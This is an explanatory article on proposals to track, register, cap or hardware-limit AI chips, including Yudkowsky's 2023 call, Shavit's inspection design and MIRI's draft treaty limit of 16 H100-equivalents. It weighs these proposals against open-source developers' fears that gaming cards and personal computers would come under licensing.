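# Proposals to track GPUs and the fear of licensed personal computers

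## Why AI risk advocates want to track chips, and what computer owners fear

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. People who play video games buy GPUs to draw three-dimensional scenes, and AI companies buy hundreds of thousands of larger versions to build systems such as ChatGPT. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners who think advanced AI could cause catastrophes, including human extinction, have asked governments to record who owns AI chips, check where the chips are, or cap how many anyone may hold. Open-source developers, and people who want to train AI jointly over the internet, object that such rules would spread beyond data centres. They expect a register of AI chips to lead, some years later, to licences for home computers.

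### What the chips do

A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, is a set of very large grids of numbers, called parameters or weights. To answer a question, a computer turns the words into numbers and multiplies them by each grid in turn. According to NVIDIA, which designs most AI chips, most of the work is multiplying and adding. An ordinary processor (a CPU) handles a few demanding tasks at a time, while a GPU spreads thousands of small, identical calculations across thousands of small units. This makes GPUs good at both colouring the millions of dots on a screen and multiplying grids of numbers. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the present AI boom in 2012, learned on two gaming GPUs.

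Training sets the values of a model's parameters. The computer predicts the next word of a text, measures how wrong the prediction was, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved it, and repeats this over trillions of words. Running a model, which engineers call inference, uses the parameters without changing them. The work in both is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is one multiplication or addition.

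### Why chips and not something else

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the fullest general case for governing AI through its hardware. Its nineteen authors work at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, and they do not all favour the measures they describe. Their argument starts from the three things a developer needs: data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. Data and algorithms are information, and once a method is published anyone can copy it. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object, and while one person is using it nobody else can.

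They argue that four properties make chips a practical way to regulate AI. Large stocks of chips are easy to detect, since a cluster of 20,000 H100s, Nvidia's best-known AI chip, draws more than 25 megawatts. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. And very few firms make them. When the paper appeared, Nvidia designed over 90% of data-centre GPUs, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and ASML in the Netherlands was the only supplier of the lithography machines TSMC depends on.

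Outsiders can roughly estimate how much computing power an AI company has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips, with a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI had helped by publishing its power use, and a secretive operator would be harder to measure. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that such an operator could stay hidden. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of AI smarter than people. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, they argue that as long as a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips to train, states can find every data centre that matters from its power lines, heat and size. They expect "minimal impact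 on consumer hardware".

A government could instead leave the chips alone and punish harmful uses of AI, as it does with most products. Sastry and colleagues think this comes too late for the worst risks. They estimated in 2024 that running one copy of a finished model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. Thieves can steal the model's parameters, or a company can publish them, and after that no regulator can find every copy. Sastry and colleagues would therefore monitor training, which uses many chips in a few places. They acknowledge that chip controls cannot reliably reach the small amounts of hardware needed to run a few copies or train a small specialised model.

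*Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, a reply to the paper by a critic of AI regulation in the newsletter From the New World, agrees that hardware is by far the easiest thing to restrict without violating constitutional rights. The disagreement is over what a government would do with that control.

### Six measures, from light to heavy

The proposals draw on six measures: recording sales, registering owners, verifying location, licensing, capping, and building limits into the chip. Advocates and critics often shift from one measure to another, though they would affect owners differently.

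A record of sales puts most of the burden on the seller, who must find out who the buyer is and report the transfer. Banks have long had such duties, known as customer checks or know-your-customer (KYC) rules. The buyer shows identification and perhaps states a purpose. Sastry and colleagues sketch a version in which resellers report too. If such a rule covered gaming cards, someone selling an old one online might count as a reseller.

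A chip register tracks each chip by an identifier from manufacture to disposal, and owners have to report when they resell or move one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty hardware mechanisms by how close they are to working, and it rated registers as near-term. Fewer than two dozen plants could make the relevant class of chips in 2023, so there are few factories to monitor.

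Location verification checks the owner's report of where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond proves that the chip is less than 150 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million over several years. The owner would have to keep the chip connected and its approved software in place, which is routine in a data centre but less so for a hobbyist.

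Registration only requires owners to inform the state, while licensing requires them to get its permission, which it can refuse. Proposals usually require a licence for very large training runs or for access to very large amounts of compute, not for a single chip. Critics fear that big companies would capture the licensing office and use it against small ones.

A compute cap limits the operations in a training run or the number of chips people may hold, and nobody can apply for an exemption. The limit can be low: a draft treaty from MIRI would allow 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. The critic at From the New World likes this measure best, at least in theory, because a fixed number applies to everyone and officials can't play favourites. But the critic also predicts that politics will never produce a neutral cap.

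Finally, a manufacturer could build the limit into the chip. One design slows a chip's connections to any chip outside an approved group, so that nobody can assemble a large cluster; the US Commerce Department has asked for comment on a limit of 1 gigabyte per second. Another requires a digital permit that an authority renews remotely, and without renewal the chip drops to 1% of its speed. The owner has no forms to fill in, but someone else controls the limit, which stays with the chip through every resale. In Ansari's assessment, off-switches still need research and networking limits inside the chip are speculative. Sastry and colleagues warn that hackers or governments could abuse a remote switch, and would consider one only where the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

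### An H100, a gaming card and a laptop

US export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it does each second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The best gaming card is Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, which *This could be your last chance to grab an RTX 5090* (Bendle, 2026) still ranked first among consumer cards in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* gives its advertised speed as 3,352 trillion 4-bit operations a second, but that figure includes a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the total. Halving it and multiplying by four bits gives a TPP of about 6,700.

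| | Nvidia H100 | GeForce RTX 5090 | Typical laptop (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (TPP) | about 15,800 | about 6,700 | about 320 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | about 3,000 GB/s | about 1,790 GB/s | about 120 GB/s |
| Price | about $30,000 (2025) | $1,999 at launch (2025); about $6,400 to $9,500 (September 2026) | about $1,000 |

The laptop column assumes a machine that just meets Microsoft's minimum for its "Copilot+" label: 16 GB of memory and an AI processor doing 40 trillion 8-bit operations a second. On speed alone, it takes fewer than two and a half gaming cards, or about fifty such laptops, to match an H100. The gaming card also costs less than the H100 for the same speed. The gap was wide at the card's launch price, and the card was still cheaper at the prices third-party sellers were asking in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's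 RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*.

Fast computation helps little, though, if memory can't supply data quickly enough. A model with 30 billion parameters, at 8 bits each, takes up 30 GB, which barely fits on the RTX 5090 and does not fit on the laptop. For each word or piece of a word that a simple model of this size produces, the chip has to read all 30 GB. Memory bandwidth therefore limits a single user to about 100 pieces a second on the H100 and 60 on the RTX 5090. The limit on the laptop would be about 4 if the model fit in its memory.

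Links between chips matter most in training. A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers split the work across thousands, which must keep exchanging partial results. Nvidia gave the H100 dedicated links that carry 900 GB a second. The RTX 5090 has none. Puget Systems' *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 32GB 16123* lists its multi-GPU technology as "Not Available", and the card exchanges data with other cards in the same computer through the motherboard slot, at about a seventh of that rate. Cards in different houses have only an internet connection, and how much training they can do that way is disputed.

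### The objection and the reply

The computer owners' case starts from the first row of that table. Gaming cards and AI chips do the same arithmetic, and buyers already substitute one for the other. In September 2026, RTX 5090s were going into AI servers in bulk, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026). US export limits written with AI chips in mind already keep the card out of China, as SlashGear's *Why The RTX 5090 Gaming GPU Is Banned In China* explains. The RTX 5090 has 27% more TPP than the RTX 4090 of 2022, and if each generation brings the same gain, a single gaming card will pass the H100's TPP around 2033. A legal threshold set today at the level of one data-centre chip would by then cover ordinary gaming computers, and critics don't expect officials to raise it. Critics also worry about registers because, according to From the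 New World, states rarely demand detailed records of something and then leave it alone.

AI risk advocates reply that regulators can set the threshold far above what any home computer could reach, and can change it later. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's chips had about as much computing power as four million RTX 5090s. In 2023 the US government set 10<sup>26</sup> operations as the threshold at which companies had to report a training run, an amount that would take one RTX 5090 more than 7,000 years at full speed. Sastry and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 were data-centre AI chips. They recommend leaving consumer hardware out of the rules as far as possible and reviewing every threshold at least once a year.

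But regulators who can raise the threshold can also lower it, and the advocates' own reasoning gives them a reason to. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given level of ability with fewer operations each year. This hardly matters if the danger lies only in the most advanced models of the day, since those keep needing more chips. If instead the danger lies in some fixed level of ability, the number of chips worth worrying about shrinks every year, while home graphics cards get faster. Sastry and colleagues write that nothing in principle stops a determined group from linking many gaming GPUs, and that governments may then have to rely more on tools other than chip controls. Yudkowsky and Soares expect ever smaller numbers of chips to become dangerous if research continues. They want governments to act before that happens, because the plans that remain for afterwards have "higher costs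 to personal freedoms".

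## The 2023 call to track all GPUs sold and the first registry designs

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Yudkowsky responded that month with an essay in TIME, arguing that six months was far too short. Making AI safe once it is smarter than people could easily take thirty years, he wrote, and if the first attempt failed, nobody would be left to learn from it.

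He asked instead for an indefinite worldwide ban. Governments would close all large GPU clusters and stop all large training runs. They would cap the compute anyone may use to train an AI system, and lower the cap over the years as training algorithms became more efficient. Governments and militaries would not be exempt. States would sign agreements at once to keep the work from moving abroad, and would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The sentence "Track all GPUs sold" appears in the middle of this list.

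Yudkowsky did not explain who would keep the record, what it would contain or what a buyer would have to do. He also did not mention gaming cards or home computers. Read literally, his call to track all GPUs sold covers both, since nearly every laptop and phone contains some kind of GPU. The same literal reading puts little burden on buyers, though, and a record of sales would miss every card that people already own.

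The falling ceiling could matter more to people at home, because it applies to "anyone" and Yudkowsky named no level at which it would stop falling. He gave no numbers, but if it started at 10<sup>25</sup> operations and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a ceiling meant to hold ability constant would have to fall to about 1.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations after six years. That is roughly what one RTX 5090 can do in a year at full speed. No government could enforce a ceiling that low without watching individual gaming computers.

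The proposed airstrikes drew most of the attention. The essay came up at a White House press briefing within days, and even people who shared Yudkowsky's fears disagreed about the plan. Defenders compared it to treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, and noted that Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Critics replied that neither country had nuclear weapons, whereas China does. They thought risking nuclear war made sense only to someone who, like Yudkowsky, was almost certain that AI would otherwise kill everyone.

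### Eight H100s, and a "maybe" for gamers

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggested that nobody should hold more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. On the book's website, under the heading *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, they confirm that it would be illegal for an individual to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. They also want to ban some research.

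They admit that this has a downside, but they think it would affect few people, because nine H100s cost at least $270,000. They do not claim that nine chips are dangerous, but they argue that nobody knows how large a data centre can get before it becomes risky. They would rather spoil some interesting projects with a limit that is too low than set one so high that everyone dies.

The price argument is weaker for gaming cards, if those count. Nineteen RTX 5090s have more TPP than eight H100s. At the card's launch price they would have cost about $38,000, and at the prices sellers were asking in September 2026 they would cost between $122,000 and $180,000. Hardly any household owns nineteen, but a small company or a university group might. If gaming cards keep getting faster at the recent rate, ten will be enough after three more generations. The reasoning from ignorance also has no natural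 stopping point. If not knowing the safe size justifies a limit of eight, a discovery that made small clusters more useful would justify four. (MIRI's later draft treaty allows twice as many.)

On the journalist Ezra Klein's podcast in autumn 2025, Klein asked Yudkowsky what he would do with fifteen years to prepare and no power to stop AI altogether. Yudkowsky said he would build an off switch, and for that he would track "all the GPUs", or all the AI-related ones, or all systems with more than one GPU. He added that you could "maybe get away with" letting people have GPUs for "their home video game systems". People have since repeated that he is happy for gamers to keep their GPUs, but he was more hesitant than that. The specialised AI chips would go into a limited number of data centres under international supervision, so that if a frightening incident gave humanity a warning, it would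 already have the means to back off. The computer scientist Cal Newport played the passage in order to argue against it in *The Case Against Superintelligence*, an episode of his own podcast.

Yudkowsky moved through three versions of the rule in one sentence, and they treat owners differently. A rule for AI-related GPUs could exempt gaming cards, depending on who writes the definition. A rule for systems with more than one GPU would cover a home computer with two gaming cards, which some hobbyists build to run AI models that do not fit on one. The concession is tied to playing games, and Yudkowsky went on to say that AI systems should be trained and run only on tracked GPUs. Someone who used an untracked gaming card to chat with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, would be breaking that rule even though the card was legal.

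### Shavit's design for inspecting chips

Officials can use a register to see who owns a chip, but not what the owner is doing with it. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), published in the same month as the TIME essay, Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way to find out. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) Shavit assumed that governments might one day agree on rules for large training runs, such as a duty to report them or to get approval first, and asked how they could tell whether companies and other governments were obeying. He did not call for a ban. His model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries with nuclear power are not secretly making weapons.

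Harmful and harmless training runs look the same from outside because they use the same chips and differ only in code and data. Shavit's solution uses the model's parameters. While a cluster trains a large model, each chip holds a slice of the parameters in memory. Their values depend on everything that has gone into the run so far, including the data, the settings and the random starting point, so a copy of one slice is a kind of fingerprint of the whole run.

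The chip takes the fingerprint itself. Its firmware, built-in software signed by the manufacturer, interrupts the chip at random moments, on average once every ten days in Shavit's example. It copies the parameters to the owner's own storage and computes a hash of them, a short code that anyone with the parameters can recompute but nobody can reverse. The firmware then either stores the hash where the owner can't alter it or sends it to a central server and keeps the chip frozen until a receipt arrives. The timing is random so that the owner can't swap in fake parameters just before a copy.

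The owner keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model. Inspectors at first receive only hashes of it. Later the owner loads the real transcript onto a small offline cluster that both sides trust. The cluster repeats a few segments of the training and checks that they lead to the fingerprint. It can also check the finished model against the rules. The inspectors learn whether the run was legal without seeing the data or the parameters.

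Shavit's inspection scheme depends on a register of chips, because without one an owner could train on chips in a secret warehouse and show inspectors only the others. A group of governments would keep the register, recording chips from the factory onward. Inspectors would pick chips from it at random, check their serial numbers and stored hashes, and look for signs of tampering. They could visit the data centre, or the owner could send the server to a neutral site.

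Shavit also calculated how many chips the inspectors would need to see. Let H be the number of FLOPs in the run they want to catch, a the number one chip does in a day, T the length of the run in days, and C the number of chips the owner has. The run needs at least H/(aT) chips, so a chip drawn at random took part in it with probability H/(aTC). With a copy every ten days on average and a check every month, a chip that took part holds evidence with probability 1 − e<sup>−3</sup>, or 95%. The chance that n draws all miss is then

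(1 − 0.95 × H/(aTC))<sup>n</sup>

A run of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs would occupy 314 H100s for a year. If the owner has 100,000 H100s, each randomly chosen chip has a 0.3% chance of showing evidence of the run, and inspectors need to check about 770 over the year for a 90% chance of catching it. Shavit assumed ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and calculated that this would take 232,000 checks a year. One inspector can make at least 1,000 checks a year, so 232 inspectors would be enough, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

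Spot checks are practical for policing giant training runs but would become impractical if governments lowered the threshold far enough to cover small ones. Under the same formula, the number of checks is inversely proportional to the size of the run. To catch a run the size of the one that produced GPT-3 in 2020, inspectors would need about 24,300 checks a year on the same 100,000 chips. For a run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPs, which a single RTX 5090 could do in under a year, they would have to check every chip seven or eight times a year.

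### Small users under Shavit's rules

Shavit deliberately excluded home computers, and gave the RTX 4090, the best gaming card of the time, as an example. Individuals who buy AI chips could also be exempt, as long as they hold a small share of the total. He would also exempt some chips for teaching and small-scale research, because compliance would cost those users too much.

Owners who are not exempt would have to do more than register their chips. If an inspector picks a chip that was used only for a small run, the owner would still have to produce the transcript, because without it nobody could tell a small run from part of a large one. A university laboratory with registered chips would have to archive every experiment. The firmware also needs to know where in memory the parameters are. One solution Shavit mentions, and calls more invasive, is to have a server trusted by the inspectors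 approve each program before the chip can run it, much as Apple does with iPhone apps. The chip has no simple way to distinguish AI training from, say, climate modelling. Shavit would therefore let owners keep some chips out of the system at first, and have governments press them to bring in more over time.

He acknowledged that nobody had a proven method for detecting a forged transcript and that researchers had already fooled earlier versions of the technique. He also noted that hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use in 2023, many without the necessary security features and some in places governments might never find.

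In an appendix, Shavit considered what would happen if people learned to train large models on consumer cards. Governments could then look for data centres directly or regulate the fast network switches that clusters of these cards may need. They might also retrofit the consumer chips with monitoring, "so long as they can be detected". He seems to mean cards gathered into a hidden cluster, since he had already rejected policing personal computers. But the method would work on any card, and Nvidia had already used signed firmware to slow cryptocurrency mining on its GPUs. Shavit also expected that governments would gradually have to track smaller quantities of AI chips as algorithms improved.

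### Howard's reply

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches deep learning free online, wrote the fullest reply from the open-source side. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) mainly attacks *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for developers of the most capable models. Shavit co-wrote the white paper, and Howard thanks him for helping to strengthen the critique.

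Howard compares an AI model to a computer or a pen, a tool that can do almost anything, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee, he argues, has to withhold the model and let the public use only a restricted service such as ChatGPT. The few people with the full model then have far more power than everyone else, and can use it to build the next one faster. Others will try to steal the model, or spend the roughly $100 million that Howard thought a leading one cost to train. People will also compete to control the licensing board, since it decides who may build the most powerful technology in the world. If AI is as powerful as its critics fear, he concludes, this imbalance could itself destroy society. The economics blog Marginal Revolution recommended the essay in *Jeremy Howard on AI Safety and the Age of Disenlightenment* (2023), writing "let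 us not forget these basic truths".

Howard also thinks that limits on compute can't work. He says that in 2023 the world had more computing power for games than for AI, and that gamers could install a small program and lend their cards to a shared training run. Volunteers had lent their computers in the same way to SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of alien life. He mentions the programmer George Hotz, who was designing a home AI machine to draw as much power as an electric car charger, the most a house can use "without arousing suspicion". Howard infers that the white paper's goals would require bombing data centres, as Yudkowsky had proposed, and surveilling every computer in the world.

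The fear of licensed personal computers is close to what Yudkowsky's 2023 wording implied. "All GPUs" includes gamers' cards, although recording who bought a card is very different from monitoring what its owner does with it. The later exemption for gamers brings back the problem of untracked computing, because a million exempt cards could in principle be combined in a training run that would not appear in any register.

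Howard's case against Shavit relies partly on a quotation that does not fit. He cites Shavit's remark that enforcing "such rules" through hardware would mean "surveilling and policing individual citizens' use of their personal computers". Howard appears to apply this to rules on training, but Shavit was explaining why he did not want to use chips to enforce rules on how people use existing models. Howard's other argument does not depend on the quotation. If people can train a dangerous model on home computers linked over the internet, a system that watches only data-centre chips will miss it, and governments will have to accept that or extend the system. Shavit knew of research suggesting that such training was possible, "though with substantial cost and speed penalties", so his exemption for home computers is safe only if those penalties are large enough to make such training impractical.

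The argument about concentrated power applies differently to the two proposals. Yudkowsky's 2023 plan would have closed the big clusters to everyone, including companies and armies, so no privileged group would have held the best models. His 2025 version would leave such a group, because somebody has to run the supervised data centres. Shavit shares Howard's worry but draws the opposite conclusion. He writes that private companies already hold huge stocks of chips with no real public oversight, and that inspections would make them accountable. He also thinks many models should be open to everyone, and wants rules only for the most dangerous.

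Howard argues that governments should regulate how AI is used, because a model is a mathematical function that does nothing until someone connects it to something. They should regulate high-risk applications, require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and protect that infrastructure. If a desktop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, he says, securing all the DNA printers would be a smaller and less invasive job than restricting all the world's computers. Shavit, like Sastry and colleagues, objects that nobody can track the copies of a finished model. Consumer GPUs can run those copies, so a government that wanted to prevent every misuse would have to monitor personal computers. Howard would instead rely on liability and punish people after they do harm. Yudkowsky argued in TIME that an AI smarter than people might leave nobody alive to enforce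 the law.

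## MIRI's draft treaty and the limit of 16 H100-equivalents

MIRI turned Yudkowsky's demands into legal text. On 18 November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published a model treaty of fifteen articles, with a long commentary, that would stop every country from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present the treaty as an end goal and admit that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has an earlier draft with much the same commentary and the same limit on chips.

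The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries join. The two would form its Executive Council, and each would have a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would write the detailed rules, keep the records and send inspectors. The halt might last decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. People could keep using existing AI models, including open-weight ones.

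### Which training runs need permission

Under the agreement, anyone may train a model with fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPs without telling anybody. A developer needs permission to use between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs. The agreement bans training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs unless the technical body makes an exception for something it considers safe, such as self-driving cars or medical technology. Nobody may add more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOPs of further training to a model that existed before the agreement.

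A developer who wants permission must give the technical body access to all the code and data before the run starts. Inspectors from the United States and China must be present at the site, and either can refuse. The code may use only methods on an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the model while it trains and order a pause.

MIRI set the lower training threshold at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPs so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. It assumes that a chip trains at half its peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic. At that rate, one RTX 5090 would need about nine months of continuous work to reach the threshold, but a university group with eight H100s would reach it in fifteen days. To continue training, the group would need an American and a Chinese inspector on site, even though it owns too few chips to fall under the hardware rules.

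### The duties of large and small owners

The hardware rules would apply to clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, every such cluster would have to be at a site that its government has declared to the technical body. Each government would keep a register of these clusters, updated at least every 90 days, listing the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and the connections between them.

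A large data centre could stay where it is and remain privately owned. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into another owner's data centre and use it remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this burdensome, because cloud customers already work that way. For the United States, they suggest eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation.

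At a declared site, the owner would have to accept inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use, and possibly a mechanism that lets the Executive Council switch the chips off remotely. If the inspectors couldn't determine what the chips were doing, the owner would have to turn them off. A broken chip would still count as working until the technical body certified its destruction.

Someone could keep up to 16 H100-equivalents at home or in an office without declaring them, but could not combine them into a larger cluster or use them for prohibited training. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales; under the commentary, this covers sales of more than one H100-equivalent. If gaming cards count, buying three RTX 5090s at once would exceed that threshold, but buying two would not. Scher and colleagues considered requiring formal registration of all such sales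 but decided against it because they expect few unaccounted-for chips to remain once governments have found the clusters.

The articles are stricter than this commentary. One requires two weeks' notice and the technical body's approval for "any planned transfer of AI chips", with no minimum number. Another makes the technical body track each new AI chip from the factory until somebody installs it in a declared cluster. Under a literal reading, small owners could keep the chips they have, but they could not buy new ones for the office, and they would need permission to sell one. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), by one of the agreement's four authors, supports that reading. In its summary of the plan, only monitored data centres receive new chips. Since AI chips usually last only a few years, the exemption for small owners would then matter less as their hardware aged.

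Factories that can't be monitored would have to stop making AI chips, and the Executive Council could cap how many the others produce each year. Coalition members would need authorisation to sell any chip of the 28-nanometre generation or newer, not just AI chips, to countries outside the coalition. That generation dates from about 2011, so this covers the processors used in nearly all current laptops and phones. The draft does not specify whether the rule applies to a chip inside a finished laptop.

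### How the tests for a cluster combine

The first version of the agreement measured clusters only by speed. On 9 April 2026 MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced an amendment that adds a memory test of 1,280 GB, which closes a gap in the definition. What the agreement calls a "covered chip cluster" now has to meet this condition:

(speed above 253,184 TPP **or** accelerator memory above 1,280 GB) **and** (chips in the same place **or** links between machines above 25 gigabits per second in total **or** chips networked to do a job together)

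The draft treaty's definition opens with "any set of AI chips", which could include chips that aren't connected to each other, but the commentary describes clusters as interconnected chips.

Both limits are based on the H100. Sixteen H100s total 16 × 15,824 = 253,184 TPP and 16 × 80 = 1,280 GB of memory. A cluster breaks the rule if it exceeds either figure, so two standard servers with eight H100s each comply, but adding a third in the same building would exceed both.

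| | Speed each (TPP) | Memory each | Most that pass the speed test | Most that pass the memory test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 80 GB | 16 | 16 |
| GeForce RTX 5090 | about 6,700 | 32 GB | 37 | 40 |
| Typical laptop (estimate) | about 320 | 16 GB | about 790 | 80 |

The amendment makes no difference for the RTX 5090, because the 38th card already exceeds the speed limit and the memory limit would allow 40. Thirty-eight cards would have cost about $76,000 at the launch price, and between $243,000 and $361,000 at sellers' asking prices in September 2026. The $500,000 that MIRI quotes is therefore the price of reaching the limit with H100s, and reaching it with gaming cards can cost far less.

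A hobbyist's workstation with four RTX 5090s has 1.7 H100-equivalents of speed and 128 GB of memory, about a tenth of either limit. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, a well-funded university lab has a cluster of about 16 H100s, so it would have to stop adding chips or move them to a declared site. A small firm with one eight-chip server would be at half the limit. If it bought two more servers, for roughly $250,000 each, it would have to declare all three.

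The memory test matters most for machines with a lot of memory and modest speed. Apple's Mac Studio, a desktop computer available with up to 512 GB in 2025, is popular with people who run large open-weight models at home. Three with 512 GB each would hold 1,536 GB in total and cost under $30,000. They could break the limit if "accelerator memory" includes the memory that a Mac's processor and graphics share, which the definition does not specify. In its announcement of the amendment, MIRI used the term "high-bandwidth memory" instead. Data-centre chips have this kind of memory, but Macs and current gaming cards do not, so under that wording neither would add anything to the memory total.

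The wording on location and networking also causes problems. An esports arena with 38 gaming computers has its chips in one place, although nobody there is training AI. The *Summary* puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so roughly 48 to 160 ordinary PCs would match sixteen H100s. Many office buildings have that many. The networking clause applies at any connection speed, so 38 people who each owned only one RTX 5090 and lent it to a joint training run over the internet would together form a covered cluster.

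### What counts as an AI chip

These odd results depend on whether the chips in gaming cards and laptops are AI chips. The agreement defines AI chips as specialised circuits designed primarily for AI. Its examples include GPUs in general and the "neural" processors in many new laptops, and it adds that the term may include hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI. According to a note in brackets, an annex will give a more precise definition, but MIRI has not written the annex.

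The commentary takes a broad view of which chips count in clusters and a narrower one in factories. Scher and colleagues write that no bright line separates AI chips from others, and that the agreement requires monitoring of any chips above the limit that could be configured to train or run AI. In factories, however, inspectors are supposed to recognise AI chips by their high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying grids of numbers. The mildest consistent reading is that a gaming card leaves the factory untracked and counts only if somebody gathers several dozen. An office full of laptops would still be a problem on that reading. A minimum speed below which a chip does not count would solve it, but the draft has none.

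In an online exchange about the book's version, a reader complained that the text compared the H100 with ordinary processors, when the prohibition would affect owners of consumer GPUs first. A co-author of the commentary agreed that the gap between an H100 and the top consumer cards is probably less than tenfold. The co-author wrote that it would be "not so bad if we have to ban top of the line consumer GPUs", but that banning consumer laptops would be very costly or impossible. The co-author also expected the desktop GPUs that Nvidia markets for AI to come under control. The co-author held these opinions weakly and said that the drafters had largely left the definition of an AI chip to the future technical body.

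That body could also change the limit. Its director could immediately lower the size of a covered cluster where waiting "poses a security risk", and the change would stand for thirty days. Keeping it longer would require the Executive Council's approval. Neither step requires a formal amendment to the agreement. Scher and colleagues already mention eight H100-equivalents as a possible lower figure.

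### Why the limits are so low

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says it would be better to limit what AI models can do than how many FLOPs developers use, but nobody can tell what a model can do until somebody has trained it. MIRI erred on the low side, as Yudkowsky and Soares did with their eight chips, and set the ceiling at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs, below the training runs behind strong models of 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about four times as much. MIRI did not think the models of the time were dangerous, but it wanted a margin, partly because governments would need a year or two to adopt an agreement and algorithms would improve in the meantime.

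The chip limit follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that could go undeclared, would take 7.3 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPs, where training requires permission, and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, where it is banned.

The limit would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find sites with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000, but are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. MIRI admits that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters of 16. That weakens the case for such a low limit, since honest universities would comply while the owners who most worry MIRI might not. MIRI's reasons for not setting the limit even lower include this difficulty and the wish to spare consumers.

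A commenter on the published agreement thought 16 was too low and proposed about 64. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs, and nothing terrible had happened. Sixteen H100s, at half of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second each, would need 1,981 years for such a run. Suppose better algorithms make training ten times as efficient, so that 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs are enough, and suppose the world wants frontier models to stay fifty years away for any small cluster. Fifty years is about 1.6 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so the number of chips allowed is

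5 × 10<sup>25</sup> / (0.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 1.6 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 64

MIRI replied that the commenter wanted to keep small clusters from reaching the frontier, while MIRI wants to keep them from reaching a level 500 times lower. MIRI also noted that an H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which alone would cut the commenter's answer to 32. Another reader objected that algorithms have improved far more than tenfold over the past fifty years. If the computation needed for training fell by two-thirds each year, the tenfold margin would last about two years.

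The same improvement could bring the limit down to home computers. Scher and colleagues write that, at that rate, the size of the clusters governments have to monitor would also shrink threefold each year. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to about 0.6 after three years, which two RTX 5090s would exceed. Barnett cites estimates of up to sixtyfold a year, and at that rate one RTX 5090 would exceed the limit within a year. He writes that if a single consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through chips would probably become infeasible.

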